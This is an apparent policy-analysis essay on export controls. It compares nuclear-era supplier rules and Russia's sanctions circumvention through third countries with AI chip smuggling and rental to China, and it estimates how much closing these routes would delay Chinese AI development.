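Nuclear exporters in the 1970s, like chipmakers now, were few enough for governments to negotiate with. Seven supplier states began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules, so that no exporter could win business by being less careful. To evade export controls, Khan's associates ordered parts through trading firms in Dubai, much as chip smugglers are accused of ordering servers through companies in Singapore.

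Libya's 10,000 centrifuges are comparable in number to the thousands of chips in a large training cluster. But a Dubai trading company has hardly any innocent reason to order centrifuge parts, whereas thousands of companies lawfully buy AI chips, and the industry sells millions of them a year. Once nuclear investigators had recognised the parts, they could often treat the order itself as evidence, but finding an AI server in Johor does not by itself prove wrongdoing.

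Losing a shipment also does less damage to an AI project than to a nuclear program. A centrifuge doesn't work without its rotor, so one missing type of part can hold up a whole plant, but a Chinese company that loses a tenth of its smuggled chips can still use the rest. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer that depends on smuggling has to keep risking the loss of new shipments.

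In 2004, Washington could tell Malaysia that the whole Security Council wanted it to act, but no treaty or UN resolution obliges countries to control AI chips. However, developing countries also used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to object to the suppliers' new rules, citing its promise that members would have access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Remote access has no close nuclear equivalent, because enriched uranium has to cross a border to reach a foreign customer and a trained model doesn't. The nearest precedent dates from the mid-1970s, when American negotiators encouraged Iran to reprocess fuel only in a multinational plant that the supplier country would help run. Kissinger supported the idea in public but called it a "fraud" in private. He worried that if the host country expelled its foreign partner, the partner might not protest, for fear of damaging its other interests there.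 American companies that run data centres in the Gulf could one day face the same choice between protesting and protecting their other interests.

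## Chips reaching Russia through Turkey, the UAE, Central Asia and Hong Kong

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut off nearly all direct sales of electronics that could be used in weapons. Within months Russia was getting similar goods through other countries. The evidence on AI chip smuggling comes mostly from indictments and press reports, but economists have tracked Russia's trade in customs data. They find that American pressure could shrink the flow through one country within a couple of months, but Russia kept buying elsewhere, mostly from China and at higher prices.

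### The common high-priority list

Twelve jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, imposed export controls on Russia, according to the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly study from the Kyiv School of Economics (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). They included Singapore, which doesn't enforce the unilateral US controls on chips for China.

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share a Common High Priority (CHP) list of 50 kinds of goods, each with a six-digit customs code. The top tier is integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and can't make for itself. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. Customs officers in any country can use the codes to identify these goods, but a smuggler can declare a different code. Simola (2026) points out in *The Effects of Economic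 Sanctions on Russia* that 40 percent of the EU's pre-war trade with Russia is still unsanctioned, so smugglers have many unsanctioned codes to choose from.

The controls sharply reduced direct sales. In November 2023, EU exports of high-priority and economically critical goods to Russia were 2 percent of their pre-war value, according to EconPol (2024).

### New routes within four months

*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) did more than any other study to document the rerouting. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. EU and British exports to the three countries rose by 50 to 252 percent after the sanctions began.

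Some of that increase could have been ordinary growth, for example if Kazakhs were buying more of everything. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore simultaneously compared trade before and after the sanctions, in these countries and the rest of the world, and in sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 30 percent relative to other goods, which ordinary growth would not produce.

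This extra trade equalled only about 10 percent of the direct exports Russia had lost, though it was much more important for some 200 products. Some of the goods may never have reached Central Asia. An exporter could declare a shipment for Kyrgyzstan, send it overland through Russia, and leave it there. A later version of *The Eurasian Roundabout* finds that about half of some recorded export flows never appeared as imports in the declared destination.

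The think tank Bruegel broke down Russia's imports of battlefield goods by where they were shipped from, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*. It found that new supplies from China and Turkey took two to four months to appear, and that China's were much larger.

| Shipped from | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 50.9% | 5.7% |
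| China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| UAE | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Turkey's and the UAE's shares grew more than tenfold, which explains why they attracted so much diplomatic attention. But if both had stopped all shipments in 2023, Russia would have lost only about a tenth of these imports, even if it had found no replacement.

Much of the new trade also wasn't re-export. Ito (2026), in *EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia*, checked whether countries bought products from the EU and then sold the same ones to Russia, and found limited evidence that they did. China, India and Turkey mostly seem to have sold Russia comparable goods from other sources, including their own factories.

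### How much of the lost trade came back

Studies disagree on whether Russia's imports of high-priority goods have recovered. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that by 2023, countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost volume for 73 percent of the products on the high-priority list. Bruegel's figures also suggested that imports were back at pre-war levels. But Risinger and colleagues report that the total value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period and, according to the July 2026 edition of their tracker, still hasn't recovered.

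The studies may differ partly because they count different things. Emlinger and Lefebvre's 73 percent counts a cheap bearing the same as an expensive processor. The Kyiv tracker measures dollar value but relies on exporting countries' reports, and Risinger and colleagues warn that China and Hong Kong seem to under-report, so the true fall is probably smaller than the tracker shows. Ito finds that countries friendly to Russia offset half of the EU's $20 billion drop in sanctioned exports in 2022 and almost all of the drop in 2023. The 2023 figure seems to cover only that year's further decline, so it doesn't show that Russia recovered what it had lost in 2022.

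Russia's imports of integrated circuits, the goods most like AI chips, recovered poorly. Russia bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands in 2021, and $63 million that December, apparently to build up a stock before the invasion. Hong Kong then became the main source, but its shipments barely matched what the Netherlands alone had supplied. The later *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) suggests that many of the chips coming through Hong Kong are still Western-made. Russia had to depend on re-exports for the goods that China couldn't replace with its own, and it got less of them than before.

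### From lobbying governments to threatening banks

American, EU and British officials first visited the transit states and asked their governments to stop the trade. The EU and the United States also blacklisted local companies. The EU was still doing so in October 2026, when it listed nine companies, including two Turkish trading firms that it accused of taking part in circumvention schemes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on oil sanctions evasion* (2026). The owners of a blacklisted trading firm can easily replace it by registering another.

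On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the US Treasury sanction any foreign bank that handles a significant transaction for Russia's military industry. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said Russia was moving trade and finance through third countries to evade sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024).

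Unlike lobbying, the order didn't need the local government's agreement, because most international banks can't do without access to the American financial system. It also applied whether a bank acted "knowingly or unknowingly", as Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains. An exporter of AI chips can often say in its defence that it didn't know where they were going, but a bank handling Russian payments couldn't plead ignorance, so the safe choice was to refuse anything doubtful.

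Banks in Turkey, China, the UAE and Central Asia began delaying or refusing Russian payments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*. Turkish banks closed Russian companies' accounts, and the Kremlin complained of "blatant and aggressive U.S. pressure on Turkey", The Moscow Times reported. Turkish exports to Russia fell over the first quarter of 2024, according to the Financial Times' *Turkey’s trade with Russia drops after US pressure*.

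The banks also stopped some lawful trade. A source told Daily Sabah that Turkish machinery exports had halted only because the machines resembled military equipment. State banks still handled payments for food and medicine.

### India's surge and collapse

India, which had not been an important route before 2024, is the clearest example of pressure on a single country. In 2023 it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of goods from one tier of the list, a tier that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Monthly sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the deputy US Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent India's banking association a letter with a thinly veiled threat of sanctions. Sales rose to $137 million in August, when only China sold Russia more of these goods, then fell to $7 million in September.

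Risinger and colleagues take this as evidence of how powerful the threat was. The timing supports this reading, since the one-month lag could reflect orders already in progress. They also mention India's and Russia's efforts to balance their trade, but a gradual adjustment probably wouldn't remove 95 percent of a flow in one month. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods fell at about the same time, from $20 million in August 2024 to under $1 million in most months of 2025, though it isn't clear why.

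The effects are harder to track in the places that worried Western officials most. The UAE publishes no product-level trade statistics, and Kazakhstan's detailed figures stop in February 2024, two months after the bank order. Ito finds that Kazakhstan's exports of dual-use goods to Russia were unusually high in 2022 and 2023 but not clearly so in 2024. This might be because American warnings worked, or only because data are missing.

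China was the main alternative when these routes narrowed. B4Ukraine, a campaign coalition, argued in April 2025 that scrutiny of Turkey, the UAE and the former Soviet states had helped push the trade to China. A suspicious order is also easier to hide among China's enormous imports than among Georgia's. China's share of Russia's high-priority imports was already rising before the bank order, so pressure on the smaller countries can explain only part of the shift.

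### What Russia pays

Every study of prices finds that Russia pays more than it used to, or more than other buyers do. The estimates vary widely because they compare different things. The first row below comes from the Bank of Finland, as reported in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025).

| Source | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Finland | Chinese sanctioned goods sold to Russia, 2024 against 2021 | 87% higher (median) |
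| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Russia's import prices for high-priority goods, after the invasion against before | 122% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays China against what China's other customers pay, 2025 | about 300% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all its suppliers against the world price | under 50% higher for most of the war |

A 300 percent premium means paying four times as much. The sanctions didn't cause all of the premium, since Russia already paid China one in 2021, perhaps because it bought better or more expensive versions. Risinger and Hilgenstock also caution that their results depend heavily on choices such as how to treat extreme values.

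Ball bearings are a simpler example of the price effect. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the average price roughly doubled. Judged by value alone, the controls would appear to have failed.

Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the overall rise in import prices to bigger profit margins for sellers who faced less competition, and a smaller part to higher freight and insurance costs. The sanctions therefore moved money from Russia to companies in third countries, which gives those companies a reason to keep selling. Simola reports that Russian firms told researchers the substitutes, especially the Chinese ones, were often of lower quality.

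The bank order's effect on prices is less clear. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump in China's premium after December 2023, although it rose over the longer run. The order may have caused delays more than it raised costs, or Chinese sellers may have found small banks with no U.S. business to lose.

### Where the flows stand in 2026

China supplies around 75 to 85 percent of Russia's reported high-priority imports, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) concludes that the EU has largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most, but that circumvention is still a problem after 21 packages of sanctions.

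Shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. Warnings may therefore need repeating, even if they work at first.

Closing the main remaining route would mean confronting China. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) argue that the EU should do this by making access to its markets depend on China ending military-relevant support. The EU has leverage because it bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, but they accept that China might retaliate. The threat that India's banks took seriously in 2024 would be much riskier to carry out against China's largest banks.

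### Why AI servers may be easier to stop

A weapons maker can use ordinary chips that distributors sell by the million, and a suitcase could hold enough for many missiles. An AI server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms, and its processors alone cost about $270,000 at the average price Megaspeed reportedly paid. A frontier developer needs hundreds of such servers. The few companies that make them can refuse a buyer further orders or repairs, though the buyer may find repairs elsewhere.

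Higher prices should also hurt an AI developer more than a missile manufacturer. Chips are probably a small part of a missile's cost, so Russia can pay four times the normal price for them and still build it. Compute is one of an AI developer's largest expenses, and if it pays double for every server, as some black-market buyers reportedly do, it can afford only half as many.

Russia recovered much of its trade because Chinese factories made similar goods. The biggest difference for China is that no friendly country can make a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) assumes that after a cut-off, a country fails to replace 5 to 10 percent of its lost trade in crude oil, but 50 to 80 percent in specialised machinery and inputs. The range for machinery and inputs is a rough judgement, but Russia's trouble with integrated circuits is consistent with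 it.

AI chip controls differ from the Russia controls in other ways that favour the smuggler. Twelve jurisdictions control exports to Russia, while the controls on AI chips are mainly American and many transit states don't enforce them. AI chips are also valuable enough to justify elaborate deception, such as the replica servers in the Supermicro case. A single large sale can be worth more than India's peak monthly trade in components for Russia. The smuggler has more to gain from each deal, but somebody has to move hundreds of millions of dollars through a bank. A sanctions order like the one of December 2023 could therefore work well against bulk purchases of AI servers, but less well against small lots bought for cash.

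A Chinese developer can also rent servers that stay in Malaysia. Russia couldn't do this for its missiles, which need the chips inside them, so the customs studies can't show how much trade would move to rented compute if the smuggling routes closed.

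## How far closing these routes slows a project

If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips at once and replaced none of them, China's compute would fall by about a third and take roughly six to eight months to recover. Ending smuggling would set China's compute back about two months over the first year. The delay to China's best models would probably be much shorter, because developers can replace some of the compute and get more out of the rest.

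### Smuggled chips stay, rented chips go

Closing a smuggling route has little effect at first because the chips already smuggled into China keep running, but the effect grows as the missing shipments add up. Ending a rental removes compute the same day.

Suppose a country's compute doubles every d months and it suddenly loses a share s. It keeps 1 − s, so it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to regain its old level. That takes:

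delay in months = d × log2(1/(1 − s))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the loss. A country that loses half its compute needs one doubling, which takes d months. If d is nine months, losing a third causes a delay of about 5 months and losing a tenth a delay of about 1.4 months.

A country that regains its old level of compute is still behind its old path, because its compute would have kept growing during the months it spent recovering. If its growth rate doesn't change, it stays that many months behind.

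The nine months comes from Epoch AI, which found that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is a figure for new global capacity, and China's total stock may grow at a different rate. Other measures give other values of d:

- The world's total stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which means it doubled about every 7.6 months.
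- OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, which means a doubling every six months.
- The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found.

China's stock of AI compute is probably growing more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it isn't conclusive, but a d of 12 months or more is plausible for China.

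| Compute doubles every | Lose 10% | Lose a third | Lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 months | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 1.4 months | 5.3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 1.8 months | 7.0 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 2.7 months | 10.5 months | 18 months |

Losing the same amount of compute delays a country longer if its compute is growing slowly. Pressure on the Netherlands and South Korea limits how fast China can make its own chips, so losing rented chips does more damage.

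### How much of China's compute is at stake

The median estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.03 million H100 equivalents rented, 660,000 smuggled, and 1.2 million bought legally or made domestically. Rented compute was therefore about 36 percent of the total and smuggled compute about 23 percent.

The share of compute lost by closing a smuggling route depends on how long the route has been closed. If smuggled chips would have made up a share f of all new compute, the loss after t months is f × (1 − 2^(−t/d)), where d is the doubling period in months. The loss is half of f after one doubling period and never exceeds f. The table below assumes that smuggling would otherwise have grown at the same rate as other sources of compute, and that nothing replaces the lost chips except where stated.

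| What happens | Share lost | Delay if d = 9 | Delay if d = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling stops (after one year) | 11–14% | 2 months | 2 months |
| All rentals end, half replaced | 18% | 3 months | 3 months |
| All rentals end | 36% | 6 months | 8 months |
| Both routes close (after one year) | 47–49% | 9 months | 11 months |

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an independent forecast published in December 2026, gives a similar result for the last row. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to licensed H200 sales, would make the American total 12 times the Chinese total in 2027, rather than 6 times. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much compute as they otherwise would. But part of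 that loss would come from ending the H200 sales, which don't go through third countries.

All these shares may be out of date. Parekh (2026), summarising reporting by The Information in the newsletter post *AI*, writes that Chinese developers turned to renting after an American crackdown on smuggling about a year earlier. If so, rentals now matter more than the table implies, and smuggling matters less. The table also counts chips that Chinese companies rent in American data centres, and the November rule doesn't seem to cover those rentals.

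Companies also differ widely from the national average. The vast majority of the Nvidia chips available to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, were in data centres outside China, and they were vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. If "vast majority" means 80 percent, losing them all would set Moonshot's Nvidia compute back about 21 months with a d of nine. A company that owns its chips in China would lose almost nothing. A government trying to slow one project therefore needs to know where that project gets its compute, which the national total doesn't show.

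### What could replace the lost chips

Replacing lost compute shortens the delay more than proportionally. If a country loses a third of its compute and replaces half of the loss, it has a sixth less than it started with, and the delay falls from 5.3 months to 2.4.

Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. On paper, they add up to roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Replacing all the rented compute would take slightly more than all of these chips.

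Chinese-made AI chips already have users, so only extra production could replace the compute lost by closing these routes. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

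Chinese production matters more over several years. In Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, the United States has 5 to 17 times as much compute as China in 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its chip industry. In a second scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent from the largest American cloud providers, and the ratio falls to between 3 and 5. Relative to that scenario, strict enforcement would reduce China's compute by about 40 percent if its chip industry expanded quickly, and by about 70 percent if it expanded slowly.

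**Licensed H200 sales.** An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100 but has more memory. Three million of them, the number the Council on Foreign Relations considered for 2026, would have provided more compute than China had from all sources at the end of 2025. If Washington licensed sales on that scale, it could undo everything gained by pressing third countries. As of late November 2026, such sales were unlikely. Parekh writes that Nvidia had announced a halt to sales to China, and that Beijing was blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones.

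A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could rent in the United States, rent at several unconnected sites, each below the American threshold, or have a proxy sign the lease. These options are all hard to arrange quickly. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, because American developers were renting so much. Moonshot scrapped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which suggests it didn't expect to avoid the rule there.

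### Getting more out of fewer chips

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. The formula accounts for this if d is the doubling time of effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose hardware doubles every nine months and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then doubles about every four months, and losing a third of the chips delays the developer by 2.4 months, compared with 5.3 months if only hardware improved.

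DeepSeek showed how large such savings can be. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 weakened for China, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a developer that loses chips will probably improve its algorithms more slowly, and the 2.4-month figure doesn't include that slowdown.

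Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to save compute. When a Chinese developer distils an American model, the American company's chips do much of the compute-intensive work. Distillation is also becoming harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have policed it much more aggressively since September 2026, and Chinese researchers say the two companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

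A country can also concentrate its remaining chips on one project. If China's total compute falls by a third, a developer whose share rises from 10 to 15 percent still has as much compute as before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Without any rented chips, China would have had about 1.9 million, so a government that pooled all of China's chips could have matched OpenAI in nominal computing power.

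In practice the chips belong to many companies, sit in many buildings and include several incompatible designs. To concentrate them, the government would also have to take them from companies that use them for shopping, video and cloud services. Concentrating only some of them is more realistic. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*).

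### One training run and everything else

A single frontier training run needs only a small part of a country's compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data on model progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

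About 33,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. That many chips would be just over 1 percent of the compute China had at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation. If its buildings could work as one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks at 40 percent of peak speed, or ten weeks at 20 percent.

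Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at some extra cost, according to Epoch AI. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Closing the third-country routes is therefore unlikely to stop a well-supplied Chinese developer from completing one large training run.

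Kaplan's figures set off a debate about whether governments can still slow AI by controlling compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that better methods have since cut the compute needed for an equally good model to about a third. Even if that guess is right, 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model that matches the frontier of months ago.

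The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's chips. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025, so 33,000 of them would have been about 3 percent. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and customers. Because of these other uses, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it favours tight chip controls and wants regulators to lower their compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. But the low training figures make compute controls look weaker, so Anthropic had little reason to invent them to support chip controls.

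A developer that loses rented chips will probably protect its main training run and cut back elsewhere. It could move customers onto Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for research, as many Chinese developers already do. Customers might then get slower answers or pay more. If that didn't free enough chips, researchers would have to run fewer experiments, which would do more damage to later models than to the next one.

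Measuring the loss in H100e may understate the harm to services. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. If a Chinese company's rented chips are newer than the ones it owns, as they often seem to be, losing them reduces its capacity to serve users by a larger share than the H100e figures show.

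Alibaba has a large cloud business to lose. Its AI cloud and computing revenue rose 53 percent to nearly 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Alibaba warned that the November rule could affect some of its plans to build data centres around the world.

Rhodium Group describes a debate over recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems helping to build their successors. If agents come to do much of a developer's research, losing chips would also leave it with fewer agents to do that work, and a shortage that now delays it by a few months could become more serious. Others, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expect self-improvement to be an ordinary step in AI development, in which case a short delay would matter much less.

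### How far behind Chinese models are

Parekh writes that in October 2026 DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones. The researchers know Chinese models well, but their estimate is informal and probably based on American models that outsiders can use.

American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. An internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on a capability index that the company calculates from many tests, according to 机器之心. Anthropic's strongest released model in early December, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Comparing only released models could therefore understate the American lead by about three months, although Chinese developers may be holding models back too.

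Chinese models led in usage during 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, but usage reflects price and availability as well as quality. Another measure, pretraining loss, shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture that later stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5.

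China trails the United States by much less in models than in compute. Rhodium Group's baseline projection for 2027 gives the United States six times as much compute as Chinese companies. If compute doubles every nine months, that is a lead of about 23 months, four to eight times DeepSeek's estimate of the gap in models. Losing half its compute would put China another nine months behind in compute but, if the same ratio held, only one to two months further behind in models.

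That calculation is crude, because it compares whole countries and assumes everything else stays the same. Chinese developers have stayed close partly by using American models' outputs. A month before the November rule, DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if they lost distillation completely, without counting any loss of chips. Losing both at once would probably slow a developer by more than the sum of the two delays, because a developer that can't distil needs more compute to make up for it.

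Developers' own accounts are gloomier than the calculation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes an industry suddenly short of methods it had long relied on. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company said he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also expect a short-term chip shortage and a stronger push to develop Chinese chips.

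These reactions came within two weeks of the rule, before existing data centres had to cut anyone off. The first real test will come after 17 February 2027, when operators that serve large Chinese customers need a licence. A model released that March would mostly reflect compute its developer used earlier, so the effect on training may not be visible until the second half of the year.

### Electricity

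Chinese companies rent compute abroad to get chips, and they have plenty of electricity at home. Cottier and Bye found that Huawei draws on China's abundant energy for its data centres, while export controls limit the chips it puts in them. If Malaysia refused power to Chinese tenants but Nvidia chips were freely available in China, the tenants could move home and lose little.

Abundant power also helps China use less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's 81,000 H100e run on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would get about 1,200 with Nvidia's B200s. Replacing a million rented H100e with these Huawei chips would therefore take about 2.1 gigawatts instead of 0.8. The extra demand would be a serious problem for a project short of electricity, but China would run out of chips before it ran out of power.

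By contrast, an American developer that has enough chips but builds in the Gulf or Southeast Asia because it can't get enough electricity at home depends on the host state to keep those chips running. If it had a fifth of its compute in Abu Dhabi and lost access to it, the formula gives a delay of about two months at OpenAI's growth rate.

But the formula assumes that the developer can keep growing elsewhere at the same speed. Connecting a new 100-megawatt data centre in the United States takes about two years, so a developer without other sites under construction could wait much longer than two months, even if it recovered its chips.

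## What makes a third country comply, bargain or refuse

Governments have usually given in to American pressure when they had little to lose by complying, or when they had no other source for what Washington could withhold. China has responded with threats of its own, but it can't yet offer AI chips in comparable numbers. Malaysia has therefore told its data centre operators to follow the American chip rules while still welcoming Chinese investors.

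### Nine cases compared

In each case below, the United States wanted another country to stop supplying or working with a US rival or a buyer the US distrusted. The entries on substitutes and visibility are rough judgements.

| Case | Demand | Threat or offer | Cost of complying | Substitute for what the US could withhold | Visibility of compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1975–78 | End sales of reprocessing plants | Looser computer controls | Plant sales, trouble at home | Not soon | High | Sales ended quietly |
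| West Germany, 1975–77 | Drop the Brazil deal | No serious threat | $2–8 billion of reactor sales | Not tested | High | Went ahead without its best centrifuge technology |
| Western Europe, 1982 | Stop supplying the gas pipeline | Cutting companies off from US goods | Large orders in a recession | Partial | High | Refused, and Washington backed down |
| Ukraine, 1998 | Cancel a turbine for Iran | Nuclear cooperation | $45 million | Partial, from Russia | High | Complied, and Russia took over the work |
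| Netherlands, 2019–24 | Stop selling China advanced chipmaking machines | US control over ASML's exports | Sales to China | Not soon | High | Complied after delays |
| UAE, 2023–24 | Remove Chinese technology from G42 | Blacklisting, or chips | Ageing Huawei equipment | Too few Chinese chips | High for equipment, low for shares | Scrapped the equipment, moved the shares to a sister company |
| India, 2024 | Stop sales of sensitive goods to Russia | Sanctions on banks | Up to $137 million a month | None for dollar banking | Fairly high | Recorded sales fell 95% in a month |
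| Malaysia, 2025 | Monitor Nvidia chips | Licence requirement | Little | Too few Chinese chips | Low | Permit rule, no prosecutions announced |
| Singapore, 2025–26 | Stop diversion | Licence requirement | Little | Too few Chinese chips | High for charges, low for chips | Prosecuted under its own laws |

The Dutch gave up valuable sales, which West European governments had refused to do in 1982, so cost doesn't fully explain who complied. Washington had more leverage over the Dutch because ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts, whereas in 1982 a French company could already make the American-designed rotors in its own factory. Refusing also might not have saved ASML's sales, because the United States was ready to impose its own controls on the machines.

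The governments that bargained best had something specific to give up and could deliver it. Sheikh Tahnoon controlled G42, and the French state controlled most of the country's nuclear industry. Ukraine only had to cancel one contract. Malaysia's concession was harder to value because nobody outside the government could tell how many chips its permit rule had stopped.

Nine cases are too few to show how often pressure works. They also leave out requests that governments granted or refused privately.

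### Control over the companies involved

Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied a similar problem in *Triadic Coercion* (2018). Israel has repeatedly threatened or attacked neighbouring states to make them act against armed groups on their territory. Pearlman and Atzili argue that this pressure fails when the host state is too weak to control the group, because punishing the state doesn't give it the means to obey.

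The UAE and Malaysia both fit this argument. Sheikh Tahnoon could order G42 to scrap its Huawei equipment, but Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, doesn't know who owns all the chips. He told parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia couldn't enforce the American rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked Washington for a list of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

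Malaysia's ignorance was partly a choice, though, since it could have required import permits soon after the American request of March 2025. The licence applications and monthly reports under the November rule should produce much of the list Johari wants, but they won't cover chips that arrived earlier.

Other cases show that a government able to control its companies may still not comply with American demands. In 1982 European governments had enough authority over their companies to order them to defy Washington. Singapore has capable police but has chosen not to make the American chip controls part of its own law. In India, Washington threatened the banks directly, so the government's ability to control its exporters mattered less.

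Chip traders are also easier to deter than the armed groups Pearlman and Atzili studied, because a trader will usually stop when the business is no longer profitable, whereas an armed group may keep fighting for its cause despite heavy losses.

### Profit and the sender's own allies

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early found that most trade with countries under American sanctions is driven by profit, and that much of it comes from America's own allies. Their companies have good commercial links, and their governments don't expect Washington to punish them severely. One of Early's main examples is Dubai's trade with Iran.

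Much of the recent evidence fits. Turkey, a NATO member, became a route for electronics bound for Russia, and a Japanese company rents Nvidia chips to Tencent. The rental was legal when the companies agreed to it, so it is sanctions-busting only in a loose sense. American companies have also profited from Chinese demand, as Oracle does in Johor.

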